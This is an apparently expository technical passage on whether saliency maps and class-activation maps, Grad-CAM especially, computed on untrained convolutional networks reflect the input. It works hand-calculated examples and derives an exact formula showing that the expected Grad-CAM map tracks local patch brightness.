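# Do saliency and class-activation maps of untrained neural networks carry information about the input?

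## What do these maps compute, and what could it mean for one to carry information?

Saliency maps and class activation maps are heatmaps that score the parts of an image by their supposed importance to a neural network's output. Engineers use them to find out, for instance, whether a classifier recognises horses by the horse or by a copyright watermark in the photograph, a real case that *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) cites. Each kind of map is produced by applying a fixed procedure to a network and an image. The procedure doesn't require training, so it also produces a heatmap for an untrained network, whose weights are still the random numbers it started with and which cannot yet recognise a horse. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed comparing such heatmaps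 with those of a trained network. If a method gives much the same heatmap for both, the heatmap doesn't help us find out what the trained network learned. Arithmetic partly determines what an untrained network's heatmap can contain, and a strip of four pixels is enough to show how.

### A network small enough to work by hand

A convolutional filter is a small grid of weights that slides across an image. At each position, it multiplies the pixels beneath it by its weights and adds the products. For example, on a grey image one pixel high and four pixels wide, with brightnesses x = (0, 1, 3, 1), a filter with weights (−1, 1) subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour and gives (1, 2, −2). The ReLU, the function max(0, x), then sets the negative value to zero, which gives the filter's activation map, (1, 2, 0). The map keeps the layout of the image, since its third entry depends only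 on the third and fourth pixels. A second filter, with weights (1, 1), adds neighbouring pixels and gives (1, 4, 4), which the ReLU leaves unchanged.

Real networks stack many such layers, each with many filters. After the last layer, a readout turns the activation maps into one logit, or raw score, per class. In ResNet, DenseNet and many other image classifiers, the readout has two steps. Global average pooling replaces each activation map with its average, here 1 and 3, and a linear layer then computes a weighted sum of the averages for each class. If the weights are −1 and 1 for "cat" and 2 and −1 for "dog", the cat logit is −1 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 2, and the dog logit is 2 × 1 − 1 × 3 = −1.

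In an untrained network these weights come from a random number generator. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) describes the usual practice of drawing each filter weight independently from a uniform or Gaussian distribution with a suitably scaled spread. The distribution is centred on zero, so positive and negative weights are equally likely. The toy network's weights are whole numbers for convenience, but they could otherwise have been drawn this way. Before training, "cat" and "dog" are only names for two sets of random numbers.

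All the maps below are computed from gradients. The gradient of a logit with respect to the pixels is a list of slopes, one per pixel, each giving how fast the logit rises as that pixel gets slightly brighter. On this strip, the ReLU sets only one value to zero, the −2 from the first filter. The cat logit then equals (2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ + x₄)/3, so its gradient is ⅓ (2, 2, 1, 1).

### Maps over the pixels

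*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced the plain gradient as a heatmap. If a score is linear in the pixels, the size of each weight is a natural measure of its pixel's importance. A deep network is not linear, but its gradient at an image gives a linear approximation near that image, so they used the gradient in place of the weights. A high value means that a small change to the pixel would change the score a lot. They displayed absolute values, and for colour images the largest absolute value among the channels. This discards the difference between evidence for a class and evidence against it. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) therefore left this version out of their comparison in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*.

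Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the brightness of its pixel. For "cat" the result is ⅓ (0, 2, 3, 1), and the black first pixel drops to zero although its slope was among the steepest. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two maps with a forecast of capital from two investments, 1.05 · x₁ + 10 · x₂. The gradient, (1.05, 10), shows that an extra pound would add more to the forecast if put into the second investment. For someone who has put 1,000 into the first and 10 into the second, gradient times input is (1,050, 100), which is how much each investment contributes to the forecast. Multiplying by the input also tends to sharpen a heatmap, but they point out that nobody knows how much of that sharpness comes from the photograph itself.

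A gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the image, and this can go wrong. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which climbs from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 its slope is zero, so the gradient gives x no credit, and neither does gradient times input, although moving x from 0 to 2 accounts for the entire output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, chooses a baseline image x′, commonly a black one, and averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the image:

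(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + t(x − x′) dt

Here y is the logit. In the example, the slope is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so the entry for x is 2 × ½ = 1, the whole change in the output. The entries always sum to the output at the image minus the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. The toy network has no biases (constants added before a ReLU), so with a black baseline, integrated gradients are identical to gradient times input. Without biases, dimming every pixel by the same factor never switches a ReLU on or off, so the gradient stays the same all along the line.

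Guided backpropagation, from *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014), changes how the gradient is computed. As an ordinary gradient passes back from the logit to the pixels, it is blocked at every ReLU whose input was negative. The guided version is also blocked wherever the backward signal is negative. The result is no longer the gradient of anything, and *Striving for Simplicity* calls it "an imputed version". For "cat", the signal to the first filter is −⅓ and is blocked, while the signal to the second is +⅓ and passes, which gives ⅓ (1, 2, 2, 1). This map is brighter in the middle than at the ends because two filter positions cover each inner pixel and only one covers each end, not because of anything in the picture. Any strip without two adjacent black pixels would give the same four numbers.

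### Maps over the last activation maps

A class activation map, or CAM, is computed at the other end of the network. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, noticed that with global average pooling the logit is a weighted sum of the activation maps' averages, and that taking the weighted sum first and averaging afterwards gives the same result. The CAM is the weighted sum before averaging. Its value at position i is Σₖ wₖAₖ(i), where Aₖ is the k-th activation map and wₖ its readout weight for the class. For "cat" the map is −1 × (1, 2, 0) + 1 × (1, 4, 4) = (0, 2, 4), whose average is the logit, 2. Software then enlarges the small grid to the size of the photograph.

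CAM needs that particular readout, but Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell et al., 2016) works with any readout that has a gradient. It replaces the weight wₖ with the average slope of the logit over all Z positions of the activation map, αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i), and applies a ReLU to the resulting map to keep only the regions that raise the logit. HiResCAM, proposed by Draelos and Carin, skips the averaging and multiplies each activation by its own slope before summing over the filters. The same operation on the pixels is gradient times input.

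With global average pooling and one linear layer, CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map, apart from a constant factor and Grad-CAM's final ReLU. The logit is y = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢ Aₖ(i), so its derivative with respect to any entry of the k-th activation map is wₖ/Z. Grad-CAM averages these derivatives over positions, which leaves them unchanged because they are all equal. HiResCAM and Grad-CAM before its ReLU therefore both equal CAM divided by Z, and rescaling the map for display removes the constant. Selvaraju and colleagues derived this for Grad-CAM, and Draelos and Carin for HiResCAM. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) includes the final ReLU in the definition of HiResCAM as well, whereas Draelos and Carin treat it as part of the display. The table includes it only for Grad-CAM.

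| Map | Rule | "Cat" (logit 2) | "Dog" (logit −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | ∂y/∂xᵢ | ⅓ (2, 2, 1, 1) | ⅓ (−3, −2, 0, −1) |
| Gradient times input | xᵢ · ∂y/∂xᵢ | ⅓ (0, 2, 3, 1) | ⅓ (0, −2, 0, −1) |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | xᵢ · average of ∂y/∂xᵢ from black to x | ⅓ (0, 2, 3, 1) | ⅓ (0, −2, 0, −1) |
| Guided backpropagation | gradient that also drops negative backward signals at each ReLU | ⅓ (1, 2, 2, 1) | ⅓ (−2, 0, 2, 0) |
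| CAM | Σₖ wₖAₖ(i) | (0, 2, 4) | (1, 0, −4) |
| Grad-CAM | ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ(i)) | ⅓ (0, 2, 4) | ⅓ (1, 0, 0) |
| HiResCAM | Σₖ Aₖ(i) · ∂y/∂Aₖ(i) | ⅓ (0, 2, 4) | ⅓ (1, 0, −4) |

In the "dog" column, the largest contribution to the logit is the −4 at the third position, which Grad-CAM's ReLU sets to zero. The small positive entry at the first position remains, and rescaling the map to the range from 0 to 1 gives it full brightness. A class with a negative logit can therefore have as bright a heatmap as any other class, and a network whose logits are all close to zero can also produce bright heatmaps.

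With other readouts, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM no longer agree. Suppose a linear layer gives each position its own weight, and a single activation map (1, 4, 4) has weights (3, 0, 0). The logit is 3 and comes entirely from the first position. HiResCAM gives (3, 0, 0). Grad-CAM averages the slopes to 1 and gives (1, 4, 4), so its highest values are at positions that cannot affect the logit. Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse this failure for untrained networks. HiResCAM avoids it when the readout is a single linear layer, because its entries are the terms that add up to the logit, apart from the bias. Draelos and Carin acknowledge that neither method has this guarantee when the readout has several fully connected layers.

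### Dependence on the image, the class and the training

In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) write each of these methods as a function of a model and an input. It helps to list the class separately, so that a map is a function of the weights, the image and the class. We can then change one of these while keeping the other two fixed.

Image dependence means that the map changes when the image does. The toy network's plain gradient has some image dependence. Reversing the strip to (1, 3, 1, 0) switches off different ReLUs and changes the cat gradient to ⅓ (2, 1, 2, 1), but doubling every brightness in the original strip leaves the gradient unchanged.

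A map is class-dependent if it changes with the class, as all the maps in the table do. This is a weaker property than being class-discriminative, which Selvaraju and colleagues use to mean that a map locates the object of the class in question. In an untrained network, switching the class from "cat" to "dog" replaces one set of random readout weights with another, so the resulting change in the map cannot have anything to do with cats or dogs.

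Training dependence means that the map changes when random weights replace the learned ones. A map must be sensitive to the weights to show what the network learned, but this sensitivity is not enough, because two random draws of the weights will usually also give different maps.

The simplest possible model pulls these apart. Let f(x) = w·x, a weighted sum of the pixels with no filters and no ReLU. Its gradient is w, for every image. As Adebayo and colleagues observe, the gradient map of such a model with random weights is white noise. It depends completely on the weights, and on the class too if each class has its own w, but a photograph of a horse and a photograph of a bus give the same map. Gradient times input has entries wᵢxᵢ and depends on both weights and image. So does integrated gradients, with entries (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)wᵢ. (The derivation printed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* ends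 with a stray factor of one half, which completeness rules out.)

In this model, anyone who knows w can recover the image from gradient times input by dividing by wᵢ at every pixel where it is not zero. Much of the image remains even without w. If the weights are Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation τ, the average absolute value of wᵢxᵢ over all draws is about 0.8τ · |xᵢ|, which is proportional to the pixel's absolute value. The corresponding average for the plain gradient is about 0.8τ at every pixel, whatever the image. A heatmap can therefore contain a lot of information about the image even when the model has learned nothing, so the claim that a map "carries information" means little unless it specifies what the information is about.

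With a trained network, it is hard to say where the structure in a heatmap comes from. A bright patch over a horse might reflect what the network learned about horses, or the method might just be picking up the horse's strong outline. An untrained network has learned nothing, so any structure in its heatmap must come from the image, the architecture, the method or chance. The image can enter through the activations, through the pattern of open and closed ReLUs, or through direct multiplication by the input. The architecture contributes the local layout that convolution preserves, and artefacts such as the dim ends of the guided backpropagation map. Adebayo and colleagues add that random convolutional networks are far from featureless image processors, and that some maps resemble the output of an edge detector, which involves no training. The method determines what is multiplied, averaged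 or discarded.

The randomness in a map comes from the draw of the weights. Averaging the map over all possible draws, with the image held fixed, removes this randomness and gives the expected map. This average can lose information that individual maps carry. In the linear model, the expected value of wᵢxᵢ is zero at every pixel, although the photograph can be recovered from the map produced by almost any single draw.

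## What does Grad-CAM show on average for an untrained network?

For a simple untrained network, the Grad-CAM map averaged over random draws of the weights is a blurred map of the image's brightness. It is the same for every class, and it is just as strong over parts of the image that cannot affect the logit. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved a lower bound that suggests this, and a short calculation based on their proof gives an exact formula.

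Grad-CAM has a positive average over random weights because it ends with a ReLU, whereas gradient times input averaged to zero at every pixel in the linear model. Random weights make the weighted sum of activation maps positive as often as negative, and the ReLU sets the negative values to zero. The average is therefore highest where the sum varies most from one draw of the weights to the next.

### A network that cannot see the bottom of the image

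The network takes a greyscale image with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A single convolutional layer with V filters and a ReLU produces V activation maps, each with h rows and w columns. Max pooling divides each map into small square blocks and keeps the largest value in each, which leaves h′ rows and w′ columns. A linear layer then multiplies each pooled value by its own weight and adds the products to get the logit. All weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero and standard deviation τ, and there are no biases.

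The running example is a network with 64 filters of 5 × 5 pixels and 2 × 2 pooling blocks, applied to an image of 28 × 28 pixels, the size of the handwritten digits in MNIST. A 5 × 5 filter fits into 24 positions in each direction, so h = w = 24. Pooling halves this to h′ = w′ = 12, so each filter has 12 × 12 = 144 readout weights.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues then cut the network off from part of the image by setting the readout weights for the lower half of every pooled map to zero. This leaves 72 random weights per filter in the example. Filter positions just above the middle of the map also cover some pixels below the middle of the image, so the logit in the example can depend on the top 16 rows of pixels but not on the bottom 12. A heatmap of what the network used should be empty over those 12 rows.

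### The weight of each activation map

Proposition 1 of Taimeskhanov and colleagues gives a formula for αᵥ, the average slope that Grad-CAM uses as the weight of the v-th activation map. The formula holds for readouts with any number of fully connected layers. Each route from a pooled value of the map to the logit passes through one unit in each hidden layer. A route contributes the product of the weights along it, or zero if any unit on it has its ReLU off. αᵥ is the sum of these contributions divided by hw, the number of positions in the activation map.

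Max pooling doesn't change this total. The logit depends only on the largest value in each block, so that value gets the block's entire slope and the others get zero. The slopes in a block therefore add up to the same number whichever value is largest.

With a single linear layer, every route consists of one weight, so αᵥ is the sum of the map's readout weights divided by hw. It doesn't depend on the image or on where the non-zero weights are. The lower half's weights are zero and add nothing to the sum, but Grad-CAM then multiplies the whole activation map by αᵥ, including the lower half. In the example, αᵥ is the sum of 72 Gaussian weights divided by 576, so it is also Gaussian, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.0147τ.

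### The published bound

Theorem 1 applies to networks with more than 20 filters. For every position (i, j) of the map, it states that

E[G(i, j)] ≥ (V − 20)/√V · √(h′w′/(16π)) · τ²/(hw) · ‖m‖

Here G(i, j) = ReLU(Σᵥ αᵥAᵥ(i, j)) is the Grad-CAM value at position (i, j), Aᵥ(i, j) is the value of the v-th activation map there, and E is the average over all draws of the filters and the readout weights. The patch m consists of the pixels that the filters cover at (i, j), and its patch norm ‖m‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. The bound is the same in the lower and upper halves of the map.

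The proof deals with the filters and the readout weights separately. As an example, we can use a completely white patch, which has 25 pixels of value 1 and therefore a norm of 5, and set τ = 1.

Before the ReLU, a filter's response to the patch is the sum of the pixel values multiplied by independent Gaussian weights. This sum is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation τ‖m‖, which is 5 for the white patch. The distribution depends on the patch only through its norm, so rearranging the pixels doesn't change it. The ReLU then sets the negative responses, on average half of them, to zero.

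Now hold the filters fixed and draw only the readout weights. The activations are then fixed numbers, and each αᵥ is Gaussian with mean zero, so the weighted sum Σᵥ αᵥAᵥ(i, j) is also Gaussian with mean zero. Its standard deviation is

(τ/hw) · √(h′w′/2) · √Y, where Y = Σᵥ Aᵥ(i, j)²

Y measures how strongly the filters as a group respond at this position. A Gaussian variable with mean zero and standard deviation s has an average of s/√(2π), or about 0.4s, after a ReLU. Applying this to the weighted sum, and then averaging over the filters, gives equation (12) of the paper:

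E[G(i, j)] = τ√(h′w′)/(2hw√π) · E[√Y]

In the example, the factor in front of E[√Y] is 0.00588.

We still need the average of √Y. The average of Y is Vτ²‖m‖²/2, or 800 for the white patch, but the square root makes the problem harder. Taimeskhanov and colleagues know of no closed form for equation (12), so they derive a lower bound. They use Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can be far from its mean, given its variance. The variance of Y is 5Vτ⁴‖m‖⁴/4, so Y is at least half its mean with a probability of at least 1 − 20/V. For the white patch, √Y is therefore at least √400 = 20 with a probability of at least 0.6875. Since √Y is never negative, E[√Y] is at least 13.75, and the expected Grad-CAM value is at least 0.081.

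With 20 filters or fewer, the guaranteed probability is zero or negative, so the bound is uninformative. The number 20 comes from Chebyshev's inequality and the choice of half the mean as the cut-off, not from any change in the network at that size.

### An exact formula

The patch norm can be taken out of the average before any bounding. Each filter response is τ‖m‖ times a standard Gaussian number, one with mean zero and standard deviation 1. √Y is therefore τ‖m‖ times a random number whose distribution depends only on how many filters there are. If c(V) is the average of that number, equation (12) becomes

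E[G(i, j)] = τ²√(h′w′) · c(V)/(2hw√π) · ‖m‖

This already shows that the expected map is exactly proportional to the patch norm.

To find c(V), count the filters that are active at the position, meaning those with a positive response, and call this number K. *The Benefits of Over-parameterization at Initialization in Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) proves that each unit of a layer with Gaussian weights and no biases is active with probability ½, independently of the others. K therefore has the same distribution as the number of heads in V coin tosses. Given K, the quantity Y/(τ‖m‖)² is a sum of K squared standard Gaussian numbers, which has a chi-squared distribution with K degrees of freedom. The average square root of such a sum is known to be √2 · Γ((K+1)/2)/Γ(K/2), where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions. Averaging over K gives

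c(V) = Σ from K = 1 to V of C(V, K) · 2^(−V) · √2 · Γ((K+1)/2)/Γ(K/2)

where C(V, K) is the number of ways to choose K filters out of V. This finite sum is a calculation from equation (12) and not a theorem that Taimeskhanov and colleagues state. Its main ingredient was already in the literature. Burkholz and Dubatovka (2018), in *Initialization of ReLUs for Dynamical Isometry*, derived the same mixture of chi-squared distributions for the squared length of a fully connected ReLU layer's output. At any one position, V filters are just such a layer applied to a single patch.

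The sum starts at K = 1 because the map is zero when no filter is active. This happens with probability 2^(−V), which is 1/2 for one filter and negligible for 64. *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks* (2021) analyzes the corresponding event in deep fully connected networks, where a single layer with no active units makes the output zero.

The factor c(V) is 0.399 for one filter, 0.712 for two and 5.60 for 64. For large V, it approaches √(V/2) from below. It is about 3% below √(V/2) at 20 filters and 1% below at 64. The table gives the resulting averages for the white patch in the running example.

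| Filters (V) | Published lower bound | Exact average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.012 |
| 20 | none | 0.090 |
| 64 | 0.081 | 0.165 |
| 256 | 0.217 | 0.332 |

For a completely black patch, every filter response is zero, so both the bound and the exact average are zero. Any other patch has a positive average, even with a single filter. With 64 filters, the bound is about half the exact average. Adding filters narrows the gap, but the bound never exceeds 71% of the exact average because the proof uses only half the mean of Y.

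The exact formula also shows that two patches with the same norm have the same expected value, whatever they depict. A lower bound proportional to the patch norm could not show this, because the expected map could stay above the bound and still respond to edges or textures in some other way.

Global average pooling changes only the constant factor. The four-pixel strip from the previous section, (0, 1, 3, 1), has three patches, with norms 1, √10 and √10. If the network's two filters and readout weights were drawn from a standard Gaussian, the average Grad-CAM map would be about (0.09, 0.30, 0.30). Neither the "cat" map nor the "dog" map from that section looks much like this average.

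### A picture of local brightness

Apart from a constant, the average Grad-CAM map of the untrained network can be computed from the image alone. Its value at each position is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values in the 5 × 5 window at that position.

Averaged over random initializations, an untrained network's Grad-CAM map for a given input is the same for every class, because the readout weights for "cat" and "dog" come from the same distribution. The maps from any one initialization usually differ between classes.

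Two identical patches have the same expected Grad-CAM value even if one is at the top of the image and the other is in the blind area at the bottom, where it cannot affect the logit. Setting half of the readout weights to zero weakens the map by the same factor everywhere. With all 144 weights per filter, the white patch would average 0.233 instead of 0.165. If each filter had only one nonzero readout weight, for the top left corner of its map, a white patch anywhere in the image would still average 0.019, and rescaling the map for display would hide how small that is. HiResCAM instead uses each position's own slope. All the slopes in the lower half of the map are zero, so HiResCAM is zero there for every draw of the weights.

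Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*, a 2025 conference version of their paper, conclude that Grad-CAM highlights every part of the image with some "activity", provided that there are enough filters. The exact formula shows that one filter is enough and that any patch that is not completely black has some activity. Nearly every patch in an ordinary photograph qualifies, so the expected map is positive almost everywhere. The locations of its highest values are therefore more informative than the locations where it is positive.

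The expected map is highest over bright areas, whether or not they contain anything. Suppose a dark animal stands in front of a pale, blank wall. The wall has a brightness of 0.9, so its patches have a norm of 5 × 0.9 = 4.5. The animal's fur alternates between 0.1 and 0.3 in a chessboard pattern, and a patch with 13 darker pixels and 12 lighter ones has a norm of 1.1. The expected map is therefore about four times as high over the wall as over the animal.

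Texture has some effect on the value. The squared norm of a patch equals its number of pixels times the sum of the squared average brightness and the variance of the brightness, so if two patches have the same average brightness, the one with more contrast gets the higher value. But a blank patch can easily get a higher value than a textured one if it is bright enough. For example, a chessboard of 13 white and 12 black pixels has a norm of 3.6, while a plain white patch of the same size has a norm of 5.

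The expected map highlights bright patches, so on some datasets a viewer might conclude that an untrained network had detected the object. MNIST digits are white on a black background, so the expected map is a blurred copy of the digit. If the digit were black on a white background, the expected map would highlight the background instead.

### Centred pixel values

The software for many image classifiers first subtracts the average brightness of the training images, so black pixels become negative and white ones positive. Theorem 1 assumes values from 0 to 1, but its proof uses only the patch norm, so the bound and the exact formula also hold for these centred images. The patch norm then measures how far the pixels are from the average grey.

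If the average brightness is 0.5, centring gives completely black and completely white patches the same norm, 2.5, and only a patch of average grey has an expected value of zero. A photograph and its negative then have the same expected map. The pale wall's norm falls from 4.5 to 2.0, while that of the animal's fur rises from 1.1 to 1.6, so the wall still ranks slightly higher. If the wall were mid-grey, with a brightness of 0.5, centring would reverse the order. The wall's norm would fall from 2.5 to 0 while the fur's rose from 1.1 to 1.6, and the expected map would pick out the animal almost perfectly.

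A Grad-CAM map of an untrained network may outline an object only because the object is brighter or darker than the dataset average. Centring the inputs by subtracting that average makes this more likely, since backgrounds such as haze or grey tarmac are often close to it. Dividing the centred values by their standard deviation, another common step, multiplies all the patch norms of a greyscale image by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change.

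### Biases and other distributions of the weights

The formula assumes that the filters have no biases. Burkholz and Dubatovka note that He initialisation, a standard recipe for ReLU networks, sets the biases to zero. Their result also covers Gaussian biases. If the biases have standard deviation σ, each filter response has standard deviation √(τ²‖m‖² + σ²) instead of τ‖m‖, and substituting this into the formula above gives the version with biases. In the running example with σ = 1, the average for the white patch rises only from 0.165 to 0.168, while the average for the black patch rises from zero to 0.033. Patches are still ranked by norm, but the contrast between dark and bright places is smaller.

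Uniform weights, the other common choice, do not give exactly Gaussian filter responses. The average of Y is still Vτ²‖m‖²/2, because it depends only on the symmetry and variance of the weights. With many filters, √Y is usually close to the square root of that average, so the expected map remains nearly proportional to the patch norm. If the filters and the readout have different standard deviations, their product replaces τ², which affects every position equally.

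Padding does affect some positions more than others. Many networks surround the image with zeros so that filters can be centred on the outermost pixels. If the mean has not been subtracted from a white image, a 5 × 5 filter centred on a corner pixel covers 9 white pixels and 16 zeros. The patch norm there is 3 instead of 5, so the corners of the expected map are 40% dimmer than its middle, even though the image is uniform.

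The formula also describes the map before software rescales it for display. The scaling factor depends on the network's random weights, so the average of the displayed heatmaps from many untrained networks should only approximately match the formula's average after rescaling.

### Deeper and residual networks

When Taimeskhanov and colleagues presented the paper in 2024, they listed theory for other architectures, such as residual networks, as future work. The extended abstract repeats the theorem for the same one-layer network and gives the focus on initialisation as the main limitation, though its experiments also find the failure in a trained network. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) builds a general framework for importance scores and derives closed-form scores for deep ReLU networks within it, but these results do not concern Grad-CAM with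 random weights. Parts of the original argument nevertheless extend to larger networks.

A readout with several fully connected layers changes only the constant, at least without the blind area. αᵥ now depends on the image, because the image determines which hidden units are active, but the symmetry of the weights removes this dependence from the average. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) proves a closely related fact: for any single input, the output of a random ReLU network has the same distribution as that of a network without ReLUs in which each hidden unit is switched off at random with probability 1/2. The same reasoning applies to slopes. A hidden unit is active only if its incoming weights match the activations it receives, so the slopes could depend on the image. But the slope from that unit to the logit is equally likely to be positive or negative,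 so a match is as likely to lower the logit as to raise it. The slopes with respect to the pooled values therefore have the same distribution for every image that activates at least one filter. The rest of the derivation is unchanged, and the expected map is again exactly proportional to the patch norm.

Adding convolutional layers makes the expected map blurrier. The last filters then take a patch of the previous layer's activations as input instead of a patch of pixels, and the expected map is proportional to the average norm of that patch. If the previous layer has many filters, its total squared activation at each position is nearly proportional to the squared norm of the pixels it covers there. With two layers of 5 × 5 filters and no pooling between them, the expected map at each position is therefore close to the square root of a weighted sum of squared brightness over a 9 × 9 window.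 The central pixel has 25 times the weight of a corner pixel, because 25 of the first layer's patches cover it and only one covers the corner. This approximation is rough when there are few filters per layer, because neighbouring positions share the same filters, so their activations are correlated, and the average norm depends on those correlations too.

The readout part of the proof is the most general because it assumes nothing about how the network computes its activation maps. If the readout is a single linear layer with independent Gaussian weights, with or without global average pooling, the Grad-CAM map averaged over those weights is proportional to √Y, the overall strength of the activations at each position. This holds for residual networks, in which each block of layers adds its input to its output. It also holds for a trained network in which only the final layer has been replaced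 with random weights, and there √Y can reflect what the filters have learned.

In those networks, however, √Y may not follow the brightness of the image. A residual block adds its input to the randomly filtered version, and batch normalisation, which many such networks use, shifts and rescales each activation map using statistics from many images. Both change how the strength of the activations relates to the patch norm, so the brightness formula would have to be derived separately for these networks.

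## What does the class-activation map of one particular untrained network show?

Grad-CAM on an untrained network gives the map for one random draw of the weights, which can look nothing like the average over all draws. Each position in the map has about a one in two chance of being nonzero. Similar patches tend to light up together, so the map does depend on the image, but the random weights determine which patches light up.

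Except where a source is named, the figures below are calculations from the one-layer model of the previous section and not published results.

### On or off

A position is nonzero in the map if its signed sum Σᵥ αᵥAᵥ(i, j), the Grad-CAM value before the final ReLU, is positive. In the proof by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, this sum is Gaussian with mean zero once the filters are fixed. If at least one filter is active at the position, the sum is therefore positive with probability ½, and the ReLU sets the position to zero the other half of the time.

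In the running example with 64 filters, a white patch has an average Grad-CAM value of 0.165. The value is zero in about half of all networks and averages 0.33 in the rest. With very few filters, zeros are more common because sometimes no filter is active at a position. With V filters, the chance of a positive value is ½(1 − 2^(−V)), which is 1/4 for one filter and 3/8 for two.

Reversing the sign of every readout weight gives an equally likely network with the same filters. This flips the sign of every signed sum, so the new network's map highlights exactly the active positions the original map left dark.

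### Why large areas switch together

All positions share the same filters and the same weights αᵥ, so their signed sums are correlated. If the sums were independent, the map would be a fine speckle.

The correlation depends on the angle θ between two patches, treated as lists of pixel values. Its cosine is the sum of the products of corresponding pixels, divided by the two patch norms. The angle is 0° if one patch is a dimmer copy of the other, and 90° if the products add up to zero. Before the ReLU, one filter's responses to the two patches have correlation cos θ. Once the filters are fixed, the correlation between the two signed sums is the cosine of another angle, the one between the two lists of V activations after the ReLU. Cho and Saul (2009), in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*, derived this cosine for a layer with infinitely many Gaussian units:

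ρ = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π, with θ in radians

This type of similarity measure is called an arc-cosine kernel and has been used to build classifiers that imitate large neural networks. A network with 64 filters only approximates the kernel. For patches at 90°, the correlation averages about 0.32, with a standard deviation of about 0.09 between networks.

The correlation determines how often two positions are both on or both off. *The Bivariate Normal Copula* (Meyer, 2009) gives the probability that two Gaussian variables with mean zero and correlation ρ are both negative as 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π), a result Stieltjes already knew in 1889. The probability that both are positive is the same, so the signs agree with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π.

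| Angle between patches | Correlation of signed sums | Chance of the same sign | Chance that at least 90% of the map is on, or at least 90% is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 30° | 0.88 | 0.84 | 64% |
| 60° | 0.61 | 0.71 | 30% |
| 90° | 0.32 | 0.60 | 6% |

The last column is for an idealised large map in which the angle between every pair of patches is the same. If the positions were independent, the chance would be practically zero.

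If no pixel is negative, the angle between two patches can't exceed 90°, because the products of corresponding pixels can't be negative. Most angles in a photograph should be well below that, because every patch has a positive average brightness. For example, if two patches have unrelated textures and the standard deviation of the brightness in each is half its mean, the angle between them is about 37°, and their signs agree in 81% of networks. Maps of uncentred images therefore tend to be mostly on or mostly off.

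Flat patches are an extreme case, because a light grey patch and a dark grey one are multiples of each other and so have a correlation of exactly 1 for any number of filters. Inside the flat areas of a poster, the signed sum is the area's brightness times a random number shared by all the areas. So in half of all networks every flat area lights up in proportion to its brightness, and in the other half all the flat areas are blank.

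Subtracting the average brightness changes this, because a filter that responds to flat areas lighter than average then can't respond to flat areas darker than average. Light and dark areas therefore activate different filters, whose weights αᵥ are independent. With many filters, the map highlights only the light areas in a quarter of networks, only the dark areas in a quarter, both in a quarter and neither in a quarter.

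### One random function for every patch

The signed sum at a position is F(m) = Σᵥ αᵥ ReLU(fᵥ · m), where m is the patch at that position and fᵥ · m is the v-th filter's response to it. Random initialisation determines F, and Grad-CAM applies the same F to every patch, including patches in the blind area, which cannot affect the logit. The map depends on the image because the patches do, but F has not been trained for any task.

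The previous section's example of a dark animal in front of a pale wall shows how arbitrary the result is. The table compares one position on the wall with one on the fur, in the limit of many filters.

| What lights up | Raw brightness | Average brightness of 0.5 subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 43% | 25% |
| Only the wall | 7% | 25% |
| Only the fur | 7% | 25% |
| Neither | 43% | 25% |

With raw brightness, the angle between the two patches is only 27°, so they usually switch on or off together. Centring increases the angle to 162°, which makes their signs almost independent. The fur has the higher value in 36% of networks, the wall has it in 39%, and both are blank in the remaining quarter. A user who saw a map where only the fur lights up might well conclude that the network had found the animal.

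The same holds for different classes within one network. If "cat" and "dog" have independent readout weights, their maps apply two independent functions F, built from the same filters. On average, only one of the two maps is on at half of the active positions. In an untrained network with 1,000 classes and centred inputs, the maps of about 250 classes would be on at the fur position and off at the wall position. Different maps for different classes are therefore no evidence that a network has learned to tell the classes apart.

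These probabilities apply to a class chosen in advance, but users often look at the map for the class with the highest logit. With global average pooling, the logit is the sum of the class's signed map over all positions, so choosing the highest logit also chooses a map that is mostly positive. With ten classes and every pair of patches at 60°, the map for the predicted class is on at about 94% of positions. Its values tend to be highest over bright patches that resemble the rest of the image. A user who looks only at predicted classes will therefore rarely see a blank map and will more often see something like the expected map. The link between a high logit and a mostly positive map is weaker when each position has its own readout weight, as in the running example, because the signed Grad-CAM map does not add up to the logit in that case.

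### HiResCAM before training

HiResCAM is zero wherever the readout weights are zero, but the rest of the map still follows the brightness of the image.

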